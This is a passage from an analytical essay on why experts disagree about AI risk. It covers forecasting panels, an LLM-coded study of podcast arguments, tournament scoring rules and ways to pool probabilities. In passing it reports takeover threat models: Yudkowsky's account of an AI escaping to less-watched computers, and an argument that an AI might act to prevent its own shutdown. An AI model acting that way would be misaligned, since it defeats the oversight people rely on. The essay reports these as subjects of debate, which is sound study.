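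The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the wording of its report. Ezra Karger, a co-author, defended asking panellists to forecast the panel's opinion because researchers can score those forecasts and because the question separates a stubborn expert's own view from what her colleagues will conclude. He also said the error did not greatly affect the report's five main findings, each of which has other support. titotal accepted the rest of the report but recommended also asking panellists directly for their own probability. This is sensible because a question about the panel mixes beliefs about AI with beliefs about the panel's judgement.

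Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the problem, had also complained that the question has no option for progress slower than the slow scenario, and argues that even this scenario is ambitious. In it, household robots load dishwashers in some homes by 2030, while Metaculus forecasters didn't expect a reliable general household robot until mid-2032. The comparison is imperfect because the Metaculus question has additional requirements.

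Later waves avoid the voting problem by telling panellists to assume a scenario. In Wave 9, experts estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI causes a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median estimate was 2% if progress to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. The odds are a little over five times higher in the rapid scenario, which roughly measures how much weight panellists give to the pace of AI when they judge its danger. If Bouchard is right about the slow scenario, the gap between rapid progress and little or no progress could be larger.

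Panellists give the past more weight in some forecasts than in others. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, which covers Wave 10 in June and July 2026, reports that the median expert expects rapid progress to lift growth in advanced economies from about 2% a year to 5% in 2050. Yet forecasters expect average life satisfaction worldwide to stay almost flat under every scenario, and many pointed out that neither the 2008 financial crisis nor the COVID-19 pandemic had moved it much. The same panel, assuming the same AI systems, therefore expects a break from the long-term trend in growth but not in happiness. What panellists count as good evidence may depend on the outcome they are forecasting as much as on the individual panellist.

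### Whether the reasons produce the forecasts

A panellist who cites Hassabis's announcement may have raised her forecast because of it, or she may have already expected AI to solve a Millennium problem and looked for something to support her forecast. LEAP collects forecasts and rationales in the same survey, so her rationale would read the same either way. The prizes for good rationales encourage careful writing, but they also reward persuasive arguments.

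The variance figures can't show why experts disagree. Disagreement would make up 51% of the variance whether experts differed over facts, starting probabilities, the strength of evidence or the meaning of the question. Similar forecasts don't show that experts share the same reasoning, either. In Wave 4, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* found deep disagreements behind them. Some panellists attributed the high valuations of AI companies and the rush to build data centres to a financial bubble, while others expected AI agents to raise revenue without additional staff.

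The Forecasting Research Institute plans to look for "schools of thought" by grouping panellists whose forecasts are consistently similar and then analysing each group's rationales. A repeated panel also allows a more direct test of whether a stated reason influenced a forecast, because later forecasts should change when that reason becomes stronger or weaker. Hassabis said in January 2025 that the solution might take a year or a year and a half, a period that ended in July 2026. LEAP could ask the Millennium question again and compare panellists who had cited him with others who had started from similar probabilities. Other news about AI and mathematics would affect both groups' forecasts, but if the announcement had influenced the first group, its success or failure should change that group's forecasts more.

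## Analysis of recorded arguments about AI risk

Guests on the Lex Fridman Podcast are usually interviewed for two or three hours, so they can explain their reasoning much more fully than a panellist can in a short rationale. In *Why They Disagree*, Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025) used language models to break down what guests said about AI in episodes 1 to 493, released between April 2018 and March 2026, to find the points on which optimists and pessimists disagree. The first version, from December 2025, covered arguments about existential risk and jobs, and a revision in September 2026 added arguments about human relationships.

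### From conversations to clashes

The researchers had two models, DeepSeek and Claude, separately summarise each guest's views on AI. The models then extracted the guest's conclusions and the premises behind them, including unstated ones, and sorted the premises into five types. For each task, a third model, GPT-4.1, compared the two models' answers with the source material and made the final decision.

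| Type | What the premise claims | Example from a guest |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | Something is or was the case | Countermeasures have followed every technological breakthrough |
| Forecast | Something will happen | Superintelligence will emerge gradually |
| Causal | One thing produces or prevents another | Good AI systems can be used to stop rogue ones |
| Definitional | A term covers certain things | Claims that nobody can test are speculation, not science |
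| Evaluative | Something is good or bad | Real human interaction is better than interaction with AI |

The researchers used the models to identify 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk. They paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one, leaving out pairs from the same person, which gave 9,182 pairs. The models classified 7,526 of these as true disagreements, meaning that one person could not hold both conclusions.

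Within each disagreement, the models identified clashes, meaning claims from the two arguments that cannot both be true, and classified each as one of the five types. They marked a clash as derivative if settling another clash between the two speakers would also resolve it, and as a root otherwise. A pair of arguments could have several roots.

One pair consists of the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who thinks catastrophic risks are overstated and manageable, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control of superintelligent AI. The models found seven clashes between them and marked three as roots:

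- whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up (forecast)
- whether good AI systems could stop rogue ones before the damage is permanent (causal)
- whether the history of countermeasures applies to risks that allow no recovery (factual)

### What the existential-risk debate turns on

Truong and colleagues compare the share of roots of each type with an expected share. For each pair of arguments, they divide the number of premises of that type by the total number of premises, and then they average the results over all pairs. For example, LeCun's argument has 15 premises and Yampolskiy's has 8. Twelve of these 23 premises are factual, so the expected factual share is 52%. One of the pair's three roots is factual, or 33%, which is 19 percentage points less than expected.

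| Type of clash | Share of roots | Expected share | Difference in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 40.1% | 28.6% | +11.5 (+6.4 to +16.9) |
| Forecast | 25.7% | 10.7% | +15.0 (+11.1 to +19.0) |
| Factual | 19.0% | 38.6% | −19.6 (−23.5 to −15.6) |
| Evaluative | 11.1% | 16.6% | −5.4 (−7.9 to −2.7) |
| Definitional | 4.0% | 5.5% | −1.5 (−3.9 to +1.5) |

Causal and forecast clashes together make up about two thirds of the roots. Pessimists most often argued that a superintelligent AI with the wrong goals would leave no place for humans. Optimists replied that they see no credible path to superintelligence, or that AI lacks a drive to dominate because it is designed rather than evolved. The researchers summarise this as a disagreement about whether AI is an artefact whose makers can anticipate its behaviour or a process that will surprise them.

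Each conclusion appears in dozens of pairs, so the researchers calculated the confidence intervals by repeatedly drawing new random samples of the optimistic and pessimistic conclusions and recalculating the differences. If they had treated the pairs as independent, the interval for causal clashes would have been about a sixth as wide. The intervals may still be too narrow, because one guest can contribute several conclusions that share the same assumptions. They also don't account for any mistakes the models made in labelling clashes.

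The expected shares are based on the assumption that an opponent is equally likely to dispute any premise. But people usually support a controversial conclusion with facts that their opponents already accept. Yampolskiy's premises include the impossibility of a perpetual motion machine, and LeCun's include the international bans on bioweapons. Neither man would dispute the other's point. Factual clashes are therefore likely to be rarer than expected in almost any argument between informed people, as they are in all three debates. Forecast clashes are also likely to be common when researchers pair people who disagree about the future.

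### Jobs and relationships

Comparisons between debates are more informative because the same method produced the results for each. The table gives the share of roots in the other two debates, with the expected share in brackets.

| Type of clash | Jobs | Human relationships |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 37.8% (29.0%) | 42.3% (24.0%) |
| Forecast | 47.8% (18.9%) | 10.7% (12.1%) |
| Factual | 7.5% (33.8%) | 6.9% (34.2%) |
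| Evaluative | 6.7% (15.8%) | 29.6% (25.6%) |
| Definitional | 0.2% (2.5%) | 10.4% (4.1%) |

Nearly half the roots in the jobs debate are forecasts. Optimists point out that earlier technologies destroyed old jobs but also created new ones, a precedent that LEAP panellists also cited. Some pessimists reply that the pattern will not repeat because AI can do mental work too. The two sides may therefore agree about economic history but disagree about whether AI belongs in the same reference class as earlier technologies.

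In the debate on relationships, the optimistic and pessimistic conclusions contradicted each other in only 26% of pairs, compared with 82% in the debate on existential risk. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the AI companion company Replika, cited her company's finding that 80% of conversations immediately made users feel better. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman did not challenge such measurements, but he prefers real human contact and thinks replacing it would be undesirable. Better data about users' moods would do little to settle this disagreement. Evaluative clashes like this one are much more common here than in the other debates, but with only 36 optimistic and 29 pessimistic conclusions, the researchers could not establish that they are more common than expected.

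### Disputes about evidence under other labels

None of the five types covers a disagreement about what counts as evidence, so the models could only classify such disputes as another type. The root of LeCun and Yampolskiy's disagreement, which was classified as factual, shows how this can happen. LeCun says that countermeasures have always followed technological breakthroughs, and Yampolskiy says that an existential catastrophe allows no second chance. Both claims can be true, but the two men disagree about whether a history of recoverable failures is evidence about an unrecoverable one. In terms of Bayes' rule, LeCun treats the record of countermeasures as evidence against catastrophe, with a likelihood ratio below 1, while Yampolskiy gives it a ratio close to 1. More historical research wouldn't settle this, because there can be no record of human extinction.

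The same two speakers also use competing analogies. LeCun compares AI to turbojets, which engineers made safe by refining their designs over decades. Yampolskiy compares permanently safe superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. This is another dispute about which comparison applies, but the models labelled it causal instead of factual. They also marked it as derivative, on the grounds that it would disappear if the two men agreed about how gradually AI will improve. That seems doubtful, because Yampolskiy could accept that AI will improve gradually and still think nobody can keep complex software free of bugs for a hundred years.

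The investor Marc Andreessen comes closer to stating a standard of evidence when he argues that claims about AI destroying humanity are untestable and that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof. The models paired him with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who describes how an AI might find security flaws, escape to a less closely watched group of computers and improve itself there. One root of the disagreement was whether such arguments have testable content, which the models labelled as factual. Truong and colleagues call the disagreement partly one about "what kind of claim is admissible as evidence", but the totals count it as a disagreement about facts.

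Factual clashes account for 19% of the roots in the existential-risk debate but only about 7% in each of the others. Disputes about which precedents or arguments count as evidence may explain part of the difference, but nobody has checked how many of the factual roots are such disputes.

Other disputes about evidence ended up in the evaluative category. In 31 of 21,524 clashes, the models used a label outside the five types they were instructed to use. The researchers reassigned eleven of these by hand and excluded the other twenty, which had two labels each. One of the eleven concerned whether anyone can validly assign a probability to AI catastrophe, and another concerned whether estimates of the risk justify action. Both became evaluative under the researchers' rule. These cases can't show how common disputes about evidence are, because the models labeled any others as one of the five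 types, and the researchers didn't pick those out.

Truong and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme does not separate disagreements about the world from disagreements about what justifies a belief. They also grouped the causal arguments on each side under five questions about existential risk. They describe one group, on whether precaution is premature or overdue, as partly a matter of "different evidentiary standards", but most of the optimists' arguments in that group are about priorities, such as dealing with climate change or nuclear weapons first. Two speakers argued that a valid probability requires past occurrences and a known mechanism, which is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's position on extinction forecasts. Guests rarely stated such standards explicitly, which could mean that few hold them or that guests apply them without saying so.

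### How far to trust the coding

The models supplied many of the premises themselves. Nine of the twelve arguments that the researchers print in full include at least one premise the speaker left unstated. Six of Andreessen's ten premises were unstated. To fill the gaps, the models assumed that each speaker was trying to be coherent, which is reasonable for a prepared argument but less so for an unscripted conversation. Each premise they added also had to fit one of the five types, so if a guest silently rejected long theoretical arguments, the models had no category for it.

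Two doctoral students checked the arguments that the models had extracted from thirty randomly chosen summaries. They accepted 196 of 200 arguments without reservation and found nothing invented. This is good evidence that the models can turn a summary into premises, but the students compared the arguments with the summaries, not with the original conversations, so they couldn't catch anything the summaries had distorted or left out. In an earlier check, the models had extracted only 109 arguments from the same thirty summaries, and the students said some were missing. The number nearly doubled after the revision, so it depends a good deal on how the researchers set up the models.

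The appendix includes no human check of the clash types, although the main results depend on them. The researchers report only how often the models agreed with each other. For existential risk, DeepSeek and Claude found the same clash in 74% of cases, or 60% if they had to locate it in exactly the same premises. When they found the same clash, they gave it the same type 84.6% of the time. They therefore agreed on both the clash and its type in only about 51% to 63% of cases, depending on whether the premises had to match exactly, and GPT-4.1 settled the rest.

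Agreement between models would not reveal a bias that they share. Truong and colleagues mention that Koçak and others found such a bias in 2023, when language models diagnosing conflicts from short descriptions attributed them to causal differences too often. The newer models may have improved, but if they wrongly labelled about one root in nine as causal, that would account for the whole excess of causal clashes in the existential-risk debate. The finding of excess forecast clashes is more reliable, because a bias towards causal labels would tend to understate it.

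### Guests who never met

Unlike a forecasting panel, the podcast's guests gave no probabilities for a common question. Fridman chose them for an interview show, and the researchers call them expert or "expert-adjacent". One pair in the existential-risk debate matches the film director Alex Garland with the broadcaster Tucker Carlson. A single unusual guest also has a large effect on the results, since each optimist is paired with about a hundred pessimistic arguments.

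Most of the paired guests were also not responding to each other. In the jobs debate, the researchers pair OpenAI's Sam Altman with the investor Ray Dalio, who appeared 313 episodes earlier. Some of the disagreement between such guests may come from changes in what AI systems could do between their appearances. If they had talked to each other, they might also have cleared up disagreements caused by loose wording, or revealed different standards of evidence when one rejected the other's example.

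### Whether the disagreement is about values

Truong and colleagues conclude that the existential-risk debate is mostly not about values. They answer the objection that guests may leave their values unstated by noting that the models recovered unstated premises, including 42.5% of all the evaluative premises. They add that the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, in which worried and sceptical forecasters debated AI risk for eight weeks, independently reached the same conclusion.

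Both studies indicate that people who all dread extinction can still expect very different futures. But the collaboration is weaker support than the researchers suggest. Its participants were estimating a probability, and two people can agree on a probability while disagreeing about how much society should sacrifice to reduce it, so moral disagreements had little chance to appear. The collaboration also found that the worried group gave more weight than the sceptics to long theoretical arguments. The podcast scheme can't record that difference in evidence standards, which may explain some of the disagreements about forecasts and causes that the models marked as roots.

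Truong and colleagues expect disagreements over forecasts to shrink as evidence accumulates, and causal disagreements to shrink through research and critical tests. Both remedies work only if the two sides accept the same evidence. For example, another decade of successful countermeasures would reassure LeCun but give Yampolskiy little reason to change his mind.

The researchers have released their prompts and the results for every pair, so others could measure how often this problem arises by reclassifying a random sample of the 12,761 existential-risk roots, with a sixth type for disputes about what counts as evidence. A sample of 400 would give the share of such disputes to within about five percentage points, provided the reviewers could agree on what belongs in the new type.

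## Scored forecasts as a test of rival standards

People who reject each other's evidence can still put probabilities on the same events and find out later whose forecasts were more accurate. If forecasters who trusted theoretical arguments kept beating those who waited for demonstrations, that would be a good reason to trust theoretical arguments. The scored studies so far compare domain experts with superforecasters, which tests evidence standards only indirectly because members of the same group can hold different standards.

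### The Brier score

The Brier score of a forecast is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose one forecaster gives an 80% chance that an AI system will pass a certain test this year, and another gives 40%. If a system passes, the first scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 and the second scores (1 − 0.4)² = 0.36. If none passes, they score 0.64 and 0.16. Luck has a large effect on any single question, so organisers average the scores over many questions.

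The rule rewards honesty. If a forecaster believes the probability is p but reports q, her expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The forecaster's report doesn't affect the first term on the right, and the second term is smallest when q equals p. Because the second term squares the gap between q and p, exaggerating a rare risk worsens her score only slightly, as in Narayanan and Kapoor's thought experiment.

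### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran this tournament from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were mostly experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics or other dangers. In *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, Clancy (2023) treats the tournament's forecasts as the gold standard for estimating the risk of biological catastrophe, but warns that they may be wrong.

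Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described the four stages to Rodriguez and Harris (2024) in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Participants first made forecasts alone, then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. In the third stage, the organisers merged these teams so that the two groups had to debate each other. In the last, each team read the other teams' forecasts. Participants could revise their forecasts at every stage, and they wrote more than five million words of explanation. Everyone forecast the main catastrophes and a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions. The organisers offered prizes for accuracy and good rationales.

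The table gives the median AI forecasts from Hadshar's summary of the results, written with the institute. The superforecaster figures come from 88 people and the expert figures from about 30 AI specialists.

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
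| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

The two groups gave almost the same answer, about 0.004%, for extinction by 2100 from causes outside human control, such as asteroids, so experts don't give higher numbers for every danger. Karger pointed out that forecasters can estimate a base rate most easily on this topic. The agreement therefore fits the idea that the groups diverge when they have to decide what counts as evidence. But people who gave high probabilities for AI also tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear war, so some of the gap may come from a general belief that the world is fragile rather than from arguments about AI.

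Different expectations about AI progress explain only a small part of the gap. In a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%, so the ratio between the two medians fell from about nine to six. These ratios are rough, because the question's wording differed slightly from the tournament's and only about 20 AI experts answered, but most of the disagreement still seems to be about what such systems would do.

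In their rationales, according to Hadshar, participants who doubted that advanced AI would arrive soon mentioned the poor record of past forecasts about it, while others replied that recent progress had been faster than predicted. Both arguments rely on track records. On extinction itself, worried participants relied more on theoretical arguments, for example that an AI system might act first to prevent people from shutting it down. Sceptics emphasised practical obstacles, such as the resources needed to kill millions of people in remote places.

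Few participants changed their minds, even though the organisers paid for persuasive arguments. This is weaker evidence of incompatible standards than it seems. In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one participant recalled often waiting more than a week for replies and struggling with other people's hastily written notes. Another commenter noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and suspected that the experts who stayed were unusually open to unorthodox ideas. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. A tournament with different recruits could have produced a smaller gap between the two groups.

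### Reciprocal scoring

Organisers can't wait until 2100 to pay the most accurate forecasters. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Tetlock 2022) lists slow feedback and the lack of good early indicators among the reasons ordinary tournaments are poorly suited to long-range questions. For dates after 2030, the tournament therefore used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other forecasters' answers.

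Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose dividing skilled forecasters into two independent teams and paying each forecaster more the closer her forecast is to the other team's median. They argue that this rewards the truth, starting from a simple model in which each forecaster sees the true answer plus a random error, and the errors average zero. What she sees is then her best guess of both the truth and the other team's average, because the other team is looking at the same truth. She therefore can't do better than to report what she sees.

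Forecasters might still coordinate on an answer that takes no work. Karger and colleagues imagine three people estimating deaths from pandemics over the next century, who win a prize if their answers match. They could all say zero, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, none of them gains by giving a different answer. But if everyone knows that one of the three always does the modelling, and that careful modelling leads to the same number, the others have to do it too to match.

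The model fails when the teams share an error. Suppose the true risk of some disaster is 3%, but a shared habit of thought leads both teams to estimate 0.4%. Their estimates match, so their members win prizes, while a forecaster who spots the mistake and reports 3% loses money. Karger and colleagues reply that people with strong records have little reason to expect bias in one another. This is reasonable for elections and oil prices but less convincing for extinction, because the two sides disagree about whether a good record on short-run questions is relevant at all.

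The tournament partly avoided this problem by asking participants for their own forecasts and, separately, for their predictions of what experts and superforecasters would say. A dissenter could then report her real belief without hurting her chance of a prize. However, the prize rewarded her for predicting other participants' answers, and gave her no direct reason to think harder about her own forecast.

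Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 on questions they could check within a month, on topics such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. They randomly divided 1,284 online participants into three groups. One group competed for prizes based on Brier scores, one competed to come closest to a panel of superforecasters, and one entered a lottery in which accuracy didn't matter. On the main measure, the typical errors of the first two groups were nearly identical, and both groups beat the lottery group. On a second measure, which covered each person's whole range of estimates, the Brier group did slightly better than the group matching the panel. The experiment is good evidence that people work about as hard under either rule. It can't establish that matching a panel produces accurate forecasts about 2100, because superforecasters already had a good record on short-run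 questions like these.

In the tournament, participants who were better at predicting others' forecasts gave lower probabilities of disaster. Among the top fifth of superforecasters by reciprocal score, the median probability of AI extinction by 2100 was 0.088%. Among the top fifth of AI experts it was 0.24%, less than a tenth of the figure for all AI experts, but that group had only five people. Hadshar also warns that superforecasters scored better because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, and that they were no better than experts at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a small community whose members often discuss forecasts together. A participant who assumed that others thought as she did would also have scored well at predicting superforecasters if her own estimate was low.

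### The first resolved questions

By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute scored the forecasts on these questions in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* and summarised the findings in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The table gives the probabilities they had assigned to what happened.

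| AI result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long passages) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

We can turn these figures into likelihood ratios by treating each group as a single forecaster. The experts gave the MATH result 2.3 times the probability that superforecasters did, and the other ratios range from 2.2 to 3.7. If the four results were independent, we could multiply the ratios, and the evidence would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four results reflect the same unexpectedly fast improvement in language models. If we count them as one result, the evidence favours the experts by only about 3 to 1.

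On clean energy, by contrast, superforecasters were more accurate than experts. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. Experts had expected faster change than superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on energy. A general tendency to expect new technology to succeed would produce this pattern without any special insight into AI. But the AI and climate specialists were probably mostly different people, so each group may have had its own reasons for expecting faster change.

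Across all resolved questions, neither group was significantly more accurate. The best and worst groups of tournament participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, while a sample of the educated public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

Individual forecasters also failed to beat two mechanical rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. This is the most direct test of an evidence standard in the assessment, because we know what evidence each rule uses. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which suits both rules, so the result doesn't show that forecasters should always extend trends. Predicting no change would have failed on all four AI results in the table.

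The assessment also found almost no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their beliefs about long-run risks. This weakens the case for trusting the low estimates of people with high reciprocal scores, because the participants who best predicted actual events did not give consistently lower estimates than the others.

Researchers could still have missed a real relationship. With 169 participants, a correlation must reach about 0.15 before they can confidently distinguish it from chance. If luck caused three quarters of the variation in accuracy scores, a true correlation of 0.3 would show up as only 0.15. The resolved questions also covered energy and weapons, so they would be a poor measure of judgement about AI in particular.

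Other contests had similar results on AI progress. Sarma and colleagues describe a series that Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023, in which superforecasters on the platform Hypermind underestimated benchmark scores by the most. The Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt were the best calibrated, meaning that their probabilities most closely matched how often the predicted events happened. Machine-learning researchers were better calibrated by the second year, while superforecasters still underestimated progress. This suggests that the researchers gave the first year's surprises more weight than the superforecasters did, or that they knew more about the systems due in the second year.

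A commenter on the tournament's announcement noticed that several forecasters with outstanding results in another contest, including the Metaculus crowd and a team called Samotsvety, put AI risk higher than the average superforecaster did. The commenter admits that the sample is tiny and hand-picked, but it still counts against the idea that good forecasters always end up with low estimates.

### Early outcomes from LEAP

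In November and December 2025, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asked its experts to forecast the best score any AI system would achieve on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, matching the forecast for 2030 about five years early.

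A reader of the institute's post pointed out that this score came from only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Earlier models had each solved at most one, but together they had solved three different problems, so the reader thought the advance was smaller than the score suggested. A model with a 14% chance of solving each problem would get five or more right only about 5% of the time, so luck is an unlikely explanation for a single model's score. Luck becomes more plausible when many models attempt several problem sets, because the survey question counts only the highest score. Some of the experts' error may have come from overlooking this rule rather than from misjudging AI.

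The panel's forecasts of METR's 80% time horizon may also be too low. The experts' median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, slightly above the 3.1 hours that METR reported before the survey closed. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, that result came from a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model on 8 May, 18 days after the survey opened. Measured in doublings, nearly 90% of the growth that the experts had predicted for the rest of the year had already happened. The public's median forecast of 3 hours was already too low, but the experts' forecast could still prove accurate if no model improves much on Mythos.

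Early results of this kind give a biased sample of panellists' errors. When a question asks for the best score by a deadline, a forecast can be shown to be too low as soon as a new model beats it, but it can't be shown to be too high until the deadline passes. For example, nobody could confirm that the 2022 energy forecasts were too optimistic until the 2024 figures existed. A panel that was too high as often as too low would therefore appear at first to underestimate AI.

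### What a quiet 2030 could settle

Suppose one camp gives a 5% chance to an AI catastrophe by 2030 and another gives 0.01%. If no catastrophe happens, the likelihood ratio in favour of the second camp is

(1 − 0.0001) / (1 − 0.05) = 0.9999 / 0.95 ≈ 1.05

Someone who had considered the two camps equally credible would now give the second a 51% chance of being right. About 45 such independent tests would together favour the second camp by 10 to 1. A catastrophe would favour the first camp by 500 to 1, but it would come too late to be useful.

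The tournament's actual forecasts are even harder to separate. The median AI expert gave a 0.35% chance of a catastrophe by 2030, so a quiet 2030 would favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.003. Even if no AI catastrophe happened by 2100, the factor would be about 1.11, given the experts' forecast of 12% and the superforecasters' 2.13%. A worried expert who dismisses quiet years as irrelevant is slightly wrong, but he is much closer to the truth than a sceptic who expects them to prove her right.

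Some of the tournament's other questions could provide stronger evidence. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%, so a yes would favour the experts by 9 to 1, but a no would favour the superforecasters by less than 1.1 to 1.

Even a clear win on that question wouldn't establish who is right about extinction. The two groups already agreed fairly closely about some kinds of AI progress. Experts expected AI to have written three New York Times bestsellers by 2038, and superforecasters by 2050. They disagreed much more about the consequences, which depend on regulation, weapons and how governments respond to accidents as well as on what AI can do. AI experts can point to their better forecasts of benchmark scores as evidence of relevant knowledge, and superforecasters can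 point to their record on geopolitics. Choosing between those records requires judging which kind of evidence applies to extinction risk, and the two groups already disagree about that.

The institute's later adversarial collaboration looked for short-run questions that would bring worried and sceptical forecasters closer together. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that participants expected the best question to close only about one percentage point of a 25-point gap by 2030. By their own account, then, neither side's view depended much on any particular result in the next few years.

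Panels could learn more from questions about smaller harms, provided the camps' forecasts clearly differ. Suppose the worried camp gives each of a series of independent AI accidents a 30% chance, the sceptics give each 10%, and 30% of them happen. The results of fifteen such questions would typically favour the worried camp's forecasts by about 10 to 1. But the sceptics could accept this and still deny that recoverable accidents are strong evidence about extinction, as Yampolskiy denies that past countermeasures are. Organisers would need to ask both camps beforehand how much each result would change their forecasts of extinction.

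## How the probabilities of disagreeing experts are pooled

Scored forecasts can't yet show which camp is right about extinction, so policymakers who consult a panel have to work with conflicting forecasts. Pooling combines several people's probabilities into one figure by a fixed rule. The choice of rule matters much more in the dispute over AI risk than it does when experts roughly agree. In the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, the eight-week debate between worried and sceptical forecasters, the median worried participant gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.12%. Pooling these two forecasts can give 10%, 1.7% or 0.03%, depending on the rule.

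### Means, medians and extremizing

The arithmetic mean is the sum of the probabilities divided by the number of experts. The mean of 20% and 0.12% is 10.1%, which depends almost entirely on the higher forecast. If the sceptic lowered her forecast a hundredfold, from 0.12% to 0.0012%, the mean would fall only to 10.0%.

The geometric mean of odds multiplies the odds of all n experts and takes the nth root, which is the same as averaging their log-odds. The worried expert's odds are 1/4 and the sceptic's are about 1/832. The square root of their product is about 1/58, or a probability of 1.7%. If the sceptic lowered her forecast a hundredfold, this pool would fall tenfold, to 0.17%. An expert who answers 0% makes the pool zero whatever everyone else says, so analysts who use this rule have to replace zeros with a small number they choose.

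It is unclear how much very low forecasts should affect the pooled probability. A sceptic may have good reasons for saying 0.0012% instead of 0.12%, but the difference barely changes the arithmetic mean. The geometric mean gives such differences full weight, though they may mean very little, because people's answers in this range can change by orders of magnitude with the format of the question.

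The median is the middle forecast when the experts' forecasts are ordered from lowest to highest. With an even number of experts, it is halfway between the two middle forecasts, so for two experts it equals the arithmetic mean.

All three rules give a result between the lowest and highest forecasts, which is too cautious if the experts have different evidence. Suppose two doctors both start at 50% on whether a patient has a disease. One sees a scan and the other a blood test. Each test is independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4, so each doctor ends at 80%. Someone who knew both results would multiply the ratios and get 94%. Extremizing corrects for this by moving the pooled probability further from 50%, usually by multiplying the average log-odds by a factor greater than 1. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) mentions a second justification from the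 earlier literature, that people tend to report probabilities too close to the middle. Extremizing improved scores in forecasting tournaments in two 2014 studies.

Extremizing the two AI forecasts by a factor of 1.5 gives 0.23%, and a factor of 2 gives 0.03%, which is lower than either expert's forecast. For two experts, doubling the average log-odds is the same as multiplying their odds, which is correct only if they hold independent evidence and both started at 50%. Someone who moved from 50% to 20% must have found evidence against a catastrophe. The calculation therefore treats the worried expert's 20% as evidence against one, even though he probably started well below 20% and moved up.

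The table shows how each result changes when the organisers recruit one more expert from either camp.

| Rule | One expert from each camp | Two at 20%, one at 0.12% | One at 20%, two at 0.12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 10.1% | 13.4% | 6.7% |
| Median | 10.1% | 20% | 0.12% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.7% | 4.0% | 0.7% |
| The same, with log-odds doubled | 0.03% | 0.18% | 0.005% |

With three experts, the median is 20% or 0.12% depending on which camp has two members, so recruitment can change the reported median by a factor of more than 160. The median is unstable only when a panel splits into two camps of similar size with few people between them. It is stable when opinions are spread out evenly. AI Impacts considered what would have happened to its 2023 median for extinction if the least concerned 5% of respondents had dropped out early and another 5% had skipped the question.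 The true median would then have been the 45th percentile of the recorded answers, which was 5%, the same as the recorded median.

### Combining evidence from a shared starting point

Bayes' rule gives an exact method of pooling if all the experts started from the same prior and each then saw different, independent evidence. Because each expert's odds already include the prior, multiplying the odds of n experts counts it n times, when it should count once. To correct this, we add up the experts' log-odds and subtract the log-odds of the prior n−1 times:

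pooled log-odds = sum of the experts' log-odds − (n−1) × log-odds of the prior

The result depends heavily on the prior. The table gives the likelihood ratio each expert's evidence must have had and the pooled probability for five possible shared priors.

| Shared prior | Worried expert's ratio | Sceptic's ratio | Pooled probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.0012 | 0.03% |
| 20% | 1 | 0.005 | 0.12% |
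| 1% | 25 | 0.12 | 2.9% |
| 0.12% | 208 | 1 | 20% |
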